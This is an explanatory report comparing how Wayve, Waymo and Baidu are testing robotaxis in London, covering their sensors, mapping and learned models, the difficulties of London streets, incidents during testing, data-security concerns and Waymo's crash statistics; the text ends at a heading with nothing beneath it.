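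Wayve's main answer is what it calls a safety map, which is not a street map. Shirouzu reports in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans* that the driving system produces this picture of the traffic as it develops and identifies safe paths through it. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argued that safety rules written in advance become "brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. In the cyclist example, the map should mark the space beside the van as unsafe before the cyclist swerves into it.

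An engineer could inspect that map after a near miss, which is an advantage. But Shirouzu describes the map as a product of the driving system, not an independent check. If the network failed to notice the cyclist, the map might be wrong too, so the path and the safety check could contain the same mistake. Wayve could address this concern by publishing how often the map catches errors in the planned path.

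Waymo says it could not meet its own safety standard with a purely end-to-end system. Waymo (2026) describes a separate validation layer that monitors every path its driving software proposes. Waymo and Wayve differ less than they used to, because Waymo's cars now also use a model trained end to end, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. The companies still disagree about how much conventional software and mapping a car needs around that model.

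Wayve is also working with researchers at the University of Warwick on ways to check its evidence. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) presents a standard method for testing the datasets behind self-driving systems. If a service is meant to run in heavy rain, for example, its developer should be able to show that the data cover heavy rain. A joint project, DriveSafeAI, covers how to generate test scenarios, evaluate driving models and check that simulations are valid, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

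Khastgir, the Warwick safety researcher, told Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but he would not call either approach safer. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thought safe driverless systems were at least a decade away from deployment across the whole United States. His forecast covers a much larger area than a first service in London would, so it is little help in predicting when Wayve might remove its safety drivers there.

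Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a people carrier in Japan by March 2028, so it has examined the system more closely than most outsiders. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced", but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His team was still assessing it in July.

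## How do Waymo's and Baidu's cars drive, and what have they tested in London?

Waymo and Baidu fit their cars with lidar as well as cameras and radar, and developed their systems around detailed maps made in advance. As in Wayve's car, trained neural networks now handle much of the scene interpretation and path planning. In early December 2026, both companies were still testing in London with safety drivers.

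### What the sensors measure

According to *Waymo tests robotaxis with a safety driver in London* (Awan, 2026), Waymo's London Jaguars use the fifth generation of its driving system. Eastern Eye reported that in January the company showed a version of the car made for Britain, with cameras, radar and lidar. Waymo's American Jaguars with this generation of the system have 29 cameras, six radar units and five lidars.

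A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light and times its reflection:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

If a lidar pulse comes back after 200 billionths of a second, the object it hit is 30 metres away. An error of one billionth of a second would change the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The lidar sends out huge numbers of pulses in different directions to build a three-dimensional picture made of points.

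Software that relies only on camera images must estimate distance indirectly, for instance from an object's apparent size, so it may mistake a nearby child for an adult further away. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but heavy rain or fog scatters its pulses. Radar works better in rain but gives only a rough outline of an object. Combining the three types of sensor helps make up for the weaknesses of each. For example, lidar can still detect a cyclist when low sun dazzles a camera. However, the combination requires more equipment on every car.

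### How the car finds its place on a map

A detailed map is useful only if the car's position on it is accurate to within centimetres. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, which is enough to put the car in the wrong lane. The software therefore locates the car by comparing the shapes the lidar detects with those on the map.

Suppose the software has a rough estimate of the car's position. According to the map, a car at that position would have the kerb 2.0 metres to its left and a lamp post 12.0 metres ahead. The lidar measures 1.7 and 12.4 metres, so the car must be 0.3 metres further left and 0.4 metres further back than estimated. In practice the software compares thousands of points, so one parked van missing from the map has little effect on the result.

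It can then combine this position with an estimate from the wheels and motion sensors. Say those sensors put the car 10.0 metres past a junction, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, while the map comparison gives 10.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.1. A standard method weights each estimate by 1 ÷ (typical error)², so the weights are 4 and 100:

(4 × 10.0 + 100 × 10.4) ÷ 104 ≈ 10.38 metres

The final position estimate is close to the one from the map comparison because the map comparison is much more precise. In 2018, Baidu's engineers reported typical errors of 5 to 10 centimetres from a system that combined satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors.

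The map can also store details that are hard to see from the road, such as which traffic light applies to which lane. It goes out of date when someone moves a kerb or closes a lane, so the software has to detect these changes and rely on the live sensors instead.

### Waymo's learned models

Waymo now builds its driving software around a set of neural networks that it calls the Waymo Foundation Model, which it described in December 2025. Engineers used to write many of the driving rules by hand.

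One network combines the data from the cameras, lidar and radar into a list of objects, along with long lists of numbers that preserve details the object list would lose. Another network, trained with the help of Google's Gemini model, handles scenes where what is happening matters more than where things are. For example, a burning car at the roadside may leave the lane clear, but a sensible driver would consider another route. Another part of the system uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users might do and generate paths for the car. Waymo first trains large versions of its models in data centres, then uses them to train smaller ones that can run fast enough in the car.

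Waymo can train these parts together, as in end-to-end learning, but engineers can still inspect the objects and predictions in between.

In the earlier example, a cyclist is riding towards a parked van while a bus approaches. Waymo's lidar would measure 15 metres to the cyclist and 25 metres to the van. The software might then estimate an 80% chance that she will move out and a 20% chance that she will stop behind the van. Keeping up speed would be dangerous if she moved out, so the car should slow down. If it did not, an engineer could check whether the software had missed the cyclist or had detected her but predicted the wrong movement, because those faults need different repairs.

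In 2025, Waymo's researchers tested how much such models improve with more training. Using 500,000 hours of driving data, they found that the error in prediction and planning fell as a power law of the computing used, so each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by roughly the same percentage. Performance in simulated driving also improved. The result gives Waymo a reason to build larger models, but each further improvement takes more computing than the last, and a lower average error does not guarantee good driving in rare situations.

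### Help from a distance

If cones partly block a street and Waymo's software cannot determine whether the car may pass, the car can send a question to a staff member, who looks at its camera images. The staff member can answer or suggest a path. The software can reject that path, so the arrangement appears to fit the British rule on remote assistance.

Baidu may have more to change. Syrytczyk writes in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London* that Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, reportedly gives one remote operator access to several cars, and describes remote control as a way to free stuck cars and make way for emergency vehicles. To run a driverless service in Britain, Baidu would have to show that its cars can manage with only advice from remote operators.

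### Waymo's tests in London

Waymo's staff began driving the cars by hand in December 2025, according to Leggett's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (2026). The work included mapping, and people soon saw the cars in boroughs as far apart as Ealing in the west and Barking and Dagenham in the east, as LBC reported in *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch*. Waymo had planned a test area of 259 square kilometres, about a sixth of Greater London.

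On 14 April 2026, Waymo (2026) announced its first self-driving tests in London. By then, it had tried the system on a closed course, and its drivers had covered tens of thousands of miles on the city's roads. Engineers used the data to build a simulated London for training the software. Most of Waymo's experience is still in the United States, where it reported 4 million driverless miles a week in April. At that rate, its fleet there would cover 50,000 miles in about two hours.

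Adapting the learned models to drive on the left is harder than changing the direction of each lane on the map. In American recordings, the turn across oncoming traffic is a left turn, but in London it is a right turn, and traffic goes round roundabouts clockwise. A developer can mirror old recordings to get more examples, but this also reverses the writing on signs and cannot add things that were never recorded. Eastern Eye reports that Waymo was training its cars to handle features including zebra crossings, where drivers must give way to pedestrians without a traffic light.

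Waymo had already chosen Tokyo for its first expansion abroad, newmobility.news noted. Traffic keeps left in both Tokyo and London, so some of the preparation could serve both.

One of Waymo's co-founders said in April that its core driving AI was "generalizing very well" in London, according to Semafor. This is encouraging, but it is early and comes from someone with an interest in the result. Waymo is not known to have published figures for how often its safety drivers take over there.

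Waymo had 24 cars in training in January, according to Eastern Eye, and 100 by June, according to the London Assembly (2026). If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 70,000 miles a week, so Waymo may now have driven many more miles in London than it had by April.

Testing goes on day and night, and residents have noticed. Londonist's summer overview, *Robotaxis*, mentions cars waking people in east London at night and a Waymo going the wrong way down an underpass. That would be a serious error if the software was driving, but Waymo's staff also drive the cars by hand, so the incident is little evidence about the system unless we know who was in control.

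Waymo plans several service centres across London. It says that people want to use its cars for nights out and for trips to the airports. Uber and Wayve left airport trips out of their first service.

### Baidu's system and its record

Baidu's sixth-generation model, the RT6, is an electric car designed as a robotaxi from the start, with cameras, radar and lidar. Baidu says it costs under $30,000. The lowest estimate for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars is about the same, and that excludes the price of the Jaguar. A low price matters less while every car needs a safety driver, but it would be a large advantage for a driverless fleet.

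The software comes from Apollo, a driving platform that Baidu began in 2017 and partly opened to other developers. Apollo had separate modules for locating the car, detecting objects, predicting movement and planning a path. Like Waymo, Baidu has since moved towards large learned models, and in 2024 introduced one called Apollo ADFM.

Baidu's Apollo Go has far more experience with passengers than Wayve. Apollo Go had provided 22 million rides by April 2026 and operated in 27 cities, according to *Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis hit London streets with Freenow by Lyft* (Juurikas, 2026). In the first three months of 2026 it gave 3.2 million driverless rides, or about 250,000 a week. Waymo was giving twice as many a week by May. So Baidu can run a large driverless service, though its rides were mostly in mainland China, where people drive on the right.

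Hong Kong is more relevant to London because traffic there keeps left. It was Apollo Go's first right-hand-drive market, and the company received a permit for fully driverless trials there on 23 July 2026 (ArenaEV, *Baidu's Apollo Go starts testing robotaxis in London with Freenow by Lyft*). Driverless tests began within days on Airport Island, where the city's international airport is. Electrek's *Baidu’s Apollo Go begins London robotaxi testing with Uber and Lyft* called this the first fully driverless trial in any right-hand-drive market. The trial is good evidence that Baidu has adapted its system to driving on the left, but airport roads are a much easier test than a London high street.

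### Baidu's tests in London

On 28 July, Baidu began testing RT6 cars with safety operators on urban and suburban streets in Brent, north-west London. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) described these as the first tests of a Chinese robotaxi in the city. Lyft's subsidiary Freenow announced the tests. Uber, which competes with Freenow for passengers, announced its own London testing with Baidu the same day.

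Lyft is to run the daily service with Baidu's cars and driving system. Freenow plans to offer the robotaxis alongside its taxis and private hire cars, so a customer could still get a human driver if no robotaxi were free or the trip went outside their operating area. Syrytczyk found the details of Baidu's partnership with Uber "opaque".

The size of the fleet is uncertain. In July, Dent wrote of dozens of cars, but in October Freenow's UK general manager, Danny O'Gorman, told EconoTimes that the partners had not settled on a number. He thought it could be tens of vehicles over the next year or two. The July figure may be the planned total rather than the number of cars already on the road.

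*Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (Tessier, 2026) reports that when the partners presented the RT6 in London in October, they had not given the full terms of the driverless service they want to launch in 2027.

| | Wayve | Waymo | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras and radar | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| Detailed map | No | Yes | Yes, in the system it developed in China |
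| Car in London | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Jaguar I-Pace | Apollo RT6 |
| Partners | Uber | Moove, for fleet services; bookings through Waymo's own app | Lyft and Freenow; separately, Uber |
| Cars | Up to 15 licensed for passengers | 100 in June 2026 | No firm fleet size |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Paid rides with safety drivers | Tests with safety drivers | Tests with safety drivers |
| Next date | None given for removing the driver | No new date since it missed its September target | Driverless public rides in 2027 |

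### Chinese cars and the filming of London

All robotaxis, including Waymo's and Wayve's, film passers-by without their agreement. Their cameras record faces and number plates, and their lidar records the shape of the street. But politicians from several parties have objected specifically to a Chinese company doing this.

MPs raised concerns about Chinese self-driving technology in The House's *Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?* (2026) early in the year, before Baidu's tests began. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, feared that the Chinese state could obtain information about people in Britain whom it wants to watch, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kongers and Chinese dissidents. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith wanted the government to block any pilot that used Chinese technology. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, was among those who wanted the government to wait until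 ministers could prove that there was no risk to security or public safety, a standard that no internet-connected car from any country could meet.

Their main legal argument concerns China's national intelligence law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A promise from Baidu to keep data private might therefore conflict with an order from the Chinese government. Syrytczyk, who works for the Institute for Driverless Transport, a think tank, knows of no foul play by Apollo Go in Britain.

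The UK GDPR, Britain's main law on personal data, applies to all three companies. They need a lawful reason to film identifiable people and must not keep more data than they need. They must also assess the risks before monitoring public places on a large scale. If they send personal data to a separate company in China, or let that company view it from there, they must take steps to ensure that people's protection is not materially lower than in Britain. The Information Commissioner can fine an offender up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

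This law covers only personal data, and a lidar scan of the fence around a government building may contain none. Alessandro Arduino of King's College London pointed out that such cars also collect information about urban layout and the movement of citizens, which could be useful for strategic analysis as well as for training AI.

Another worry is that someone abroad could stop the cars. A security check on 300 Chinese-made Yutong buses in Norway found that they sent data to the manufacturer. The operator, Ruter, said Yutong could in theory stop them remotely. Yutong said it needed the data to improve the buses' performance. About 700 of its buses run in Britain, where nobody has found a kill switch, according to Syrytczyk.

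The comparison with buses is limited because a driverless fleet needs a way for its operator to halt the cars in an emergency. Finding one in a robotaxi would not be suspicious, but it matters who can use it. Sobel accepted the need for such a switch but wanted the country where the cars operate to control it. Syrytczyk also warned that one faulty or malicious software update could affect a whole fleet at once. That risk also applies to Waymo and Wayve, although they don't raise fears of a hostile government.

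Baidu has promised to store its service data in the UK, Syrytczyk reports. This would make the data easier for British authorities to inspect, but engineers in China might still be able to view it or change the software. Baidu and Lyft did not answer The House's questions, though Baidu has previously denied links to the Chinese state and military. Uber said it works only with partners that comply with the law and meet its own standards on safety, security and privacy, wherever they come from. The government promised "rigorous safety and cyber-security assessments" of every proposed deployment.

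Those assessments happen only when a company applies to run a driverless service, so Baidu's cars could start filming in Brent without them. If Baidu applies, ministers could attach conditions on data to the permit, and Transport for London could refuse consent on security or privacy grounds.

Switzerland offers a possible model for such conditions. PostAuto, a public transport operator, plans to use Baidu's cars from 2027 but will own the vehicles and the data they collect. It can take the cars apart to look for hidden controls, and all remote operators must work in Switzerland and hold a Swiss driving licence. Lyft's role in London looks partly similar, because an American company would run the service with Chinese technology. But Lyft's announcement does not rule out Baidu controlling the driving software, and Syrytczyk found no public statement of which company could update the cars.

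## What makes London's streets hard for a self-driving car?

London is hard for a self-driving car mainly because road users negotiate with each other so much, often in streets too narrow for two cars to pass. The software has to judge what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians intend as well as where they are. Robotaxis already cope with crowds and roadworks in other cities, but some British rules and habits are new to them.

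### The street plan and the pace of traffic

Streets in Phoenix and much of San Francisco form a grid, while Chan compares London's network to a spiderweb dating back to Roman times. Junctions are harder for a self-driving car than finding a route, which any satnav can do. Most junctions on a grid look alike, so training on thousands of them prepares the software for much of what it will encounter. London's streets often join at odd angles or just after a bend. The software must work out which lane leads where and which traffic light applies to the car. If a wall hides the side road, the car must edge forward until the wall no longer blocks its sensors.

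The contrast between London and other cities is easy to exaggerate. In The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026), David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders recalled riding in a Waymo through downtown San Francisco at 5 p.m., in traffic that was "quite chaotic, and hilly". The Irish Times mentions that just over half of driving tests in London end in failure, but so do about half of those in Britain as a whole.

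London's traffic is also slow, which helps the software. The navigation company TomTom ranked London the fifth slowest of 500 cities in 2024, at a little over 33 minutes for 10 kilometres, or about 11 mph. More than half of London's roads have a 20 mph limit, according to Transport for London (TfL). The Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, gives a typical stopping distance of 12 metres at 20 mph and 23 metres at 30 mph.

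### Streets with room for one car

Many residential streets carry two-way traffic between two rows of parked cars. If the road is 7 metres wide and each row takes up 2 metres, 3 metres remain. That is enough room for one car about 2.1 metres wide, but not for two, so when two cars meet, one driver must pull into a gap or reverse.

The software has to detect a narrow stretch early, estimate which car will reach it first and find a gap long enough to wait in. It should also make its choice obvious, for instance by slowing down and moving over before the other driver commits. It must then interpret the other driver's response. Drivers often flash their headlights to mean "come through", although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to show that they are there. It also tells drivers never to assume that a flash is an invitation. A careful system would treat the flash as weak evidence and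 check that the other car was slowing down.

Two self-driving cars could have more trouble getting past each other than a self-driving car and a human driver would. If both always wait for oncoming traffic, neither moves, which may explain the standoff a cab driver described near Tower Bridge. Computer networks use randomness to resolve similar deadlocks. If each car independently had a 50% chance of pulling back every few seconds, exactly one would pull back in half of the attempts, and only one standoff in 32 would outlast five attempts.

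### Pedestrians

Crossing the road away from a marked crossing is not an offence in Britain. Chan contrasts this with the United States, where jaywalking is illegal, but California is closer to Britain than this suggests because, since 2023, police there may stop someone for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Waymo's cars there already encounter people crossing between junctions. On 23 January, one of the cars, with nobody on board, struck a nine-year-old crossing this way near a school in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary account by American transport safety investigators in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

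Since January 2022, Britain's Highway Code has said that turning drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing the side road or waiting to cross it. This is advice, whereas giving way to someone on a zebra crossing is a legal duty. The difficulty for software is telling whether a person at the kerb is waiting to cross or standing there for another reason, such as looking for a friend.

Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, said in The Star that the company's AI could detect the tiny movements people make before they step out. The software must also avoid false detections. Suppose a car turns past 100 people standing at kerbs, and ten of them want to cross. If it stops for nine of those ten, but also for nine of the other 90, half of its 18 stops are unnecessary.

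Parked vans can hide a pedestrian until the last moment. A human driver needs 12 metres to stop from 20 mph and covers about 6 of them before the brakes come on. Software that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need about 8 metres in similar conditions, which is still too far to stop for someone who stepped out 5 metres ahead. On a busy street the car therefore has to slow down wherever a pedestrian might be hidden.

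### Cyclists and buses

TfL estimated that people made 1.33 million cycle journeys a day in London in 2024. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. A car can't do this in a 3-metre gap between parked cars, so it must follow the cyclist, perhaps for the whole street. Cyclists also pass queues of traffic on both sides, so before a left turn the software must check for one coming up between the car and the kerb. In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, written for the charity Cycling UK, Densham (2025) said that "huge questions" remained about cyclists' safety.

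Kaity Fischer, Wayve's head of business development, told Agence France-Presse in a report carried by The Star that London has 10 times as many pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users as San Francisco, and 20 times as much road construction. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, put both at more than 10 times in CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). The reports do not explain how Wayve measured this. Greater London has about 13 times the area of San Francisco and 11 times the population, so a simple count could produce a ratio of 10 even if the average street were no busier, and a figure per mile driven would be more useful.

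Bus lanes begin and end within a few hundred metres, and many apply only at certain hours. The car must get the hours from a sign or a map, then merge in time. Black cabs may drive in most of these lanes, but private hire vehicles, such as Wayve's robotaxis, generally may not, except to pick up or drop off a passenger.

### Roadworks, box junctions and mini-roundabouts

At roadworks, the software must follow cones and temporary signals instead of the painted lines or a stored map. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars this year after several drove into closed construction areas on American highways, The Star reported. London's roadworks are mostly on slower streets, where a mistake is less likely to be deadly but can easily block the road.

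A box junction is a grid of yellow lines that drivers may not enter until their exit is clear. Drivers turning right may enter and wait if only oncoming traffic or other cars waiting to turn right are blocking them. The software has to predict whether the queue on the far side will leave a car's length of space. If it waits until the whole space is empty, another driver may take it first.

At mini-roundabouts, which are often just a painted circle, drivers give way to traffic from the right, as they do at larger ones. If cars arrive on every arm at once, each driver has somebody to the right, so the rule gives nobody priority. Drivers usually resolve this with a nod, or one of them creeps forward.

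### The problem of caution

Pedestrians can easily take advantage of a self-driving car that always gives way. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to study who goes first when a pedestrian and a car meet. Pedestrians hold back for a human driver partly because the driver may be distracted or aggressive, and they lose that reason when the car reliably stops.

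In a simple version of the argument, stepping out is worthwhile if

time saved > chance that the car fails to stop × cost of a collision

Suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out in front of a car, and considers a collision as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, her expected loss from stepping out is 1,000 seconds, so she waits. That loss falls to one second if the car's software fails only once in 10 million times, so she walks. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity around such cars, which might make cities more pleasant to walk in but would slow the cars down.

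People do not necessarily behave like this. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so the car looked empty. They observed 67 people meeting it at a crossing and a roundabout in California. Most managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to use it. But the study covered brief encounters with an unfamiliar sight, and people might become bolder once they have seen hundreds of these cars stop.

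Every car being tested in London still has a safety driver in the driving seat, so a pedestrian who looks through the windscreen sees what seems to be an ordinary driver. The tests therefore cannot yet show how the public will respond to an empty seat.

Steve McNamara, who leads the black cab drivers' association, says that self-driving cars wait for a completely clear road before pulling out, and that in parts of London one would wait "until Christmas Day". The London Assembly Transport Committee also heard evidence that the cars hesitate, and that they make unexpected manoeuvres that put people at risk. Making them less hesitant could lead to more unexpected manoeuvres, because a car that pulls out before the road is completely clear will sometimes move when others do not expect it.

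A common compromise is to creep forward. A car moving at 3 mph shows that it intends to go, yet it can stop within about half a metre if the software reacts in 0.2 seconds. This works at a junction full of slow cars, but less well with a cyclist approaching at 15 mph, who may swerve long before the car would reach her path.

### What is new and what is not?

O'Malley, a writer who favours the technology, doubts that London is a special case. He argues in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric* (2026) that downtown San Francisco is also dense and full of pedestrians and bikes. The comparison holds for crowds, but less well for how British drivers share narrow streets.

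| Feature of London | Where robotaxis already meet something similar | What is different in London |
|---|---|---|
| Many pedestrians and cyclists | San Francisco; Wuhan, with its many electric scooters | Priority for people waiting at side roads |
| Traffic that keeps left | Tokyo and Hong Kong | Little |
| Two-way streets with room for one car | Tokyo | Local habits, such as flashing headlights |
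| Roadworks | Every large city | British signs and temporary signals |
| Mini-roundabouts | Rare in American cities | Common, with priority from the right |

Panigrahi told the City AM journalist Saskia Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, that emergency sirens also vary slightly between cities and that flashing lights can have different meanings. Waymo trains its cars to recognise police hand signals. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the software can request confirmation from a remote member of staff that the officer has the authority to do so. The answer may take a few seconds, which could delay an ambulance waiting behind the car.

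Companies can avoid some of these difficulties at first. Panigrahi said Waymo would start its service with a few cars in an area smaller than its test area, and then expand. A driverless service could leave out the narrowest streets, but its early results would then not show how the cars would manage in the rest of London.

### What the test rides showed

Journalists and politicians have mostly found the rides uneventful. During the Associated Press's three-mile loop in north London in February, Wayve's car held a steady 19 mph on an open stretch and stopped hard only once, when a traffic light changed.

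That stop may not have been a mistake, depending on how far the car was from the line when the light changed, which Chan does not say. From 19 mph, a car needs about 18 metres to stop with gentle braking (2 metres per second squared) and 9 metres with firm braking (4 metres per second squared). British drivers must stop at amber unless they are so close that stopping might cause a collision, and a car 12 metres from the line could stop only by braking firmly. If the car was 30 metres away, though, the software reacted late.

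Agence France-Presse's reporter also had a smooth ride in June. The same month, Caroline Russell, who chairs the Assembly's sceptical Transport Committee, spent 15 minutes in a Wayve car in Islington. According to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026), she called the ride "really quite dull" and praised the car for obeying speed limits and keeping its distance from cyclists. Her praise carries some weight because she had no reason to flatter the company. On 1 September, two days before the public launch, another Wayve car drove a New York Times reporter past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament, through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. The reporter's article, republished by The Irish Times, does not mention the safety driver taking over.

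These rides show that the system can handle busy London streets, but they are far too short to show how often it fails. Suppose a car needed a human to take over at random, once every 50 miles on average. It would still complete a three-mile loop without help 94% of the time, and ten such loops in a row 55% of the time. But 15 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day without a safety driver, would need rescuing about 30 times a day in total.

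The company also supplies the car for a demonstration and can choose the time and the streets, including streets where its software has already driven. A better test would take place at school closing time or in heavy rain, on routes an outsider picked that day, and would count every time a human driver took over.

### Incidents involving test cars

The best-known incidents in London in 2026 involved Waymo's cars, and in two of them Waymo says that a person was driving.

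In April, a Waymo car drove through police tape on Harlesden High Street, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. Elliott's *'Driverless' taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing* described the car as fully autonomous and the officers as shocked. Waymo insisted that a human had been in control, according to Highways News' *Spitalfields residents being regularly woken by 'lost' Waymo vehicles*. The car could have been in either mode, because Waymo was just beginning its self-driving tests that month. If Waymo is right, a member of its staff drove through the tape, and the incident is not evidence about its software.

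The Spitalfields case lasted longer. NDTV, citing The Times, reported that in May residents of Elder Street, a narrow street with a metal barrier at one end, complained that Waymo's cars kept driving in at night and waking them with loud alarms. Waymo apologised and excluded the street from its routing. The cars then used a connecting road that was also a dead end and had to make multi-point turns to get out, so Waymo excluded more roads.

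Panigrahi told Saskia Koopman that the cars had been collecting data, and that few passengers in a real service would order a car to that street. This explains the number of visits but is less reassuring about the first attempted fix, which moved the problem round the corner. The nuisance put no one in obvious danger, but a driverless fleet could repeat this kind of routing mistake many times in one night.

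The most serious of the three happened late on 27 June on the Old Kent Road in south London. A Waymo car pulled out of a queue to turn right into Marcia Street and hit a motorcyclist coming the other way. Waymo told O'Malley that one of its specialists was driving manually and that the collision was at low speed. It said the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance, and that it was cooperating with the local authorities' review.

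O'Malley adds that the software had been driving along the Old Kent Road until the specialist switched it off in the stationary queue. He treats the crash as an example of how dangerous human drivers are, but one collision is not enough evidence for that or for the claim by people online that the software was to blame. If the specialist took over because the car was stuck behind the queue, the software's caution contributed to the crash even though a person was driving. Waymo's records from the car could show whether that happened.

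## What do crash records show about safety, and do they apply to London?

In American cities, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Independent researchers have found the same pattern, though their estimates of the difference are mostly smaller. Wayve and Baidu have published no comparable record. The American results are a good reason to expect Waymo's cars to do well in London, but they are not proof, and a small London fleet would need years to provide it.

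### Waymo's American record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driving seat. Most were in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million), and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on roads other than motorways with those of human drivers in the same places. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

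Its figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance. Waymo's cars had about 183, which is 82% fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars, which is 95% fewer.

The second figure is much less certain because it depends on only three crashes. If the human rates are exactly right, the 95% range from chance alone is about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms its severity.

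| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Junction crashes account for nearly half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, mostly because other drivers run into its cars.

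The method comes from studies that Waymo's staff published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The researchers started with the crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates and official estimates of the miles people drove there. They kept only the data for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets.

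They then counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars in the second way, so human drivers have to be counted that way too. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the first way for human drivers would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

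The next adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 2) = 5.2.

People do not report every crash to the police, but American rules have required robotaxi companies to report even minor ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore divides the number of injury crashes in police records by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It does not adjust the counts of crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

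### Is the comparison fair?

The adjustment for unreported crashes is open to challenge because it applies one national estimate to cities where reporting may differ. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The location adjustment matters more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while independent researchers found a rate of only 1.27. They counted only police-recorded crashes and included quieter places around the city, such as Oakland and its surroundings. Unreported crashes explain at most about 40% of the difference, so most of it probably comes from the choice of area. Waymo's own rate in the city is still 47% below the lower figure. Waymo therefore appears to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the 90% reduction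 it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on its benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that counting miles is not enough if the benchmark, geography or operating conditions do not match.

Another objection, made by Streetsblog USA (2026), is that ordinary human driving is too low a standard for judging Waymo's results. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas British law sets the standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. If such drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

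Robotaxi injury figures are lower partly because a car on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect from federal crash reports. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. This is a strong reply, because empty cars cannot explain why Waymo has so few airbag crashes.

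The authors work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but other researchers can check much of the work because Waymo publishes its miles, a list of its crashes and the benchmark data. They still have to trust the company's mileage and crash reports, and such reports can be incomplete. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA found that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully.

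### What independent researchers and insurers found

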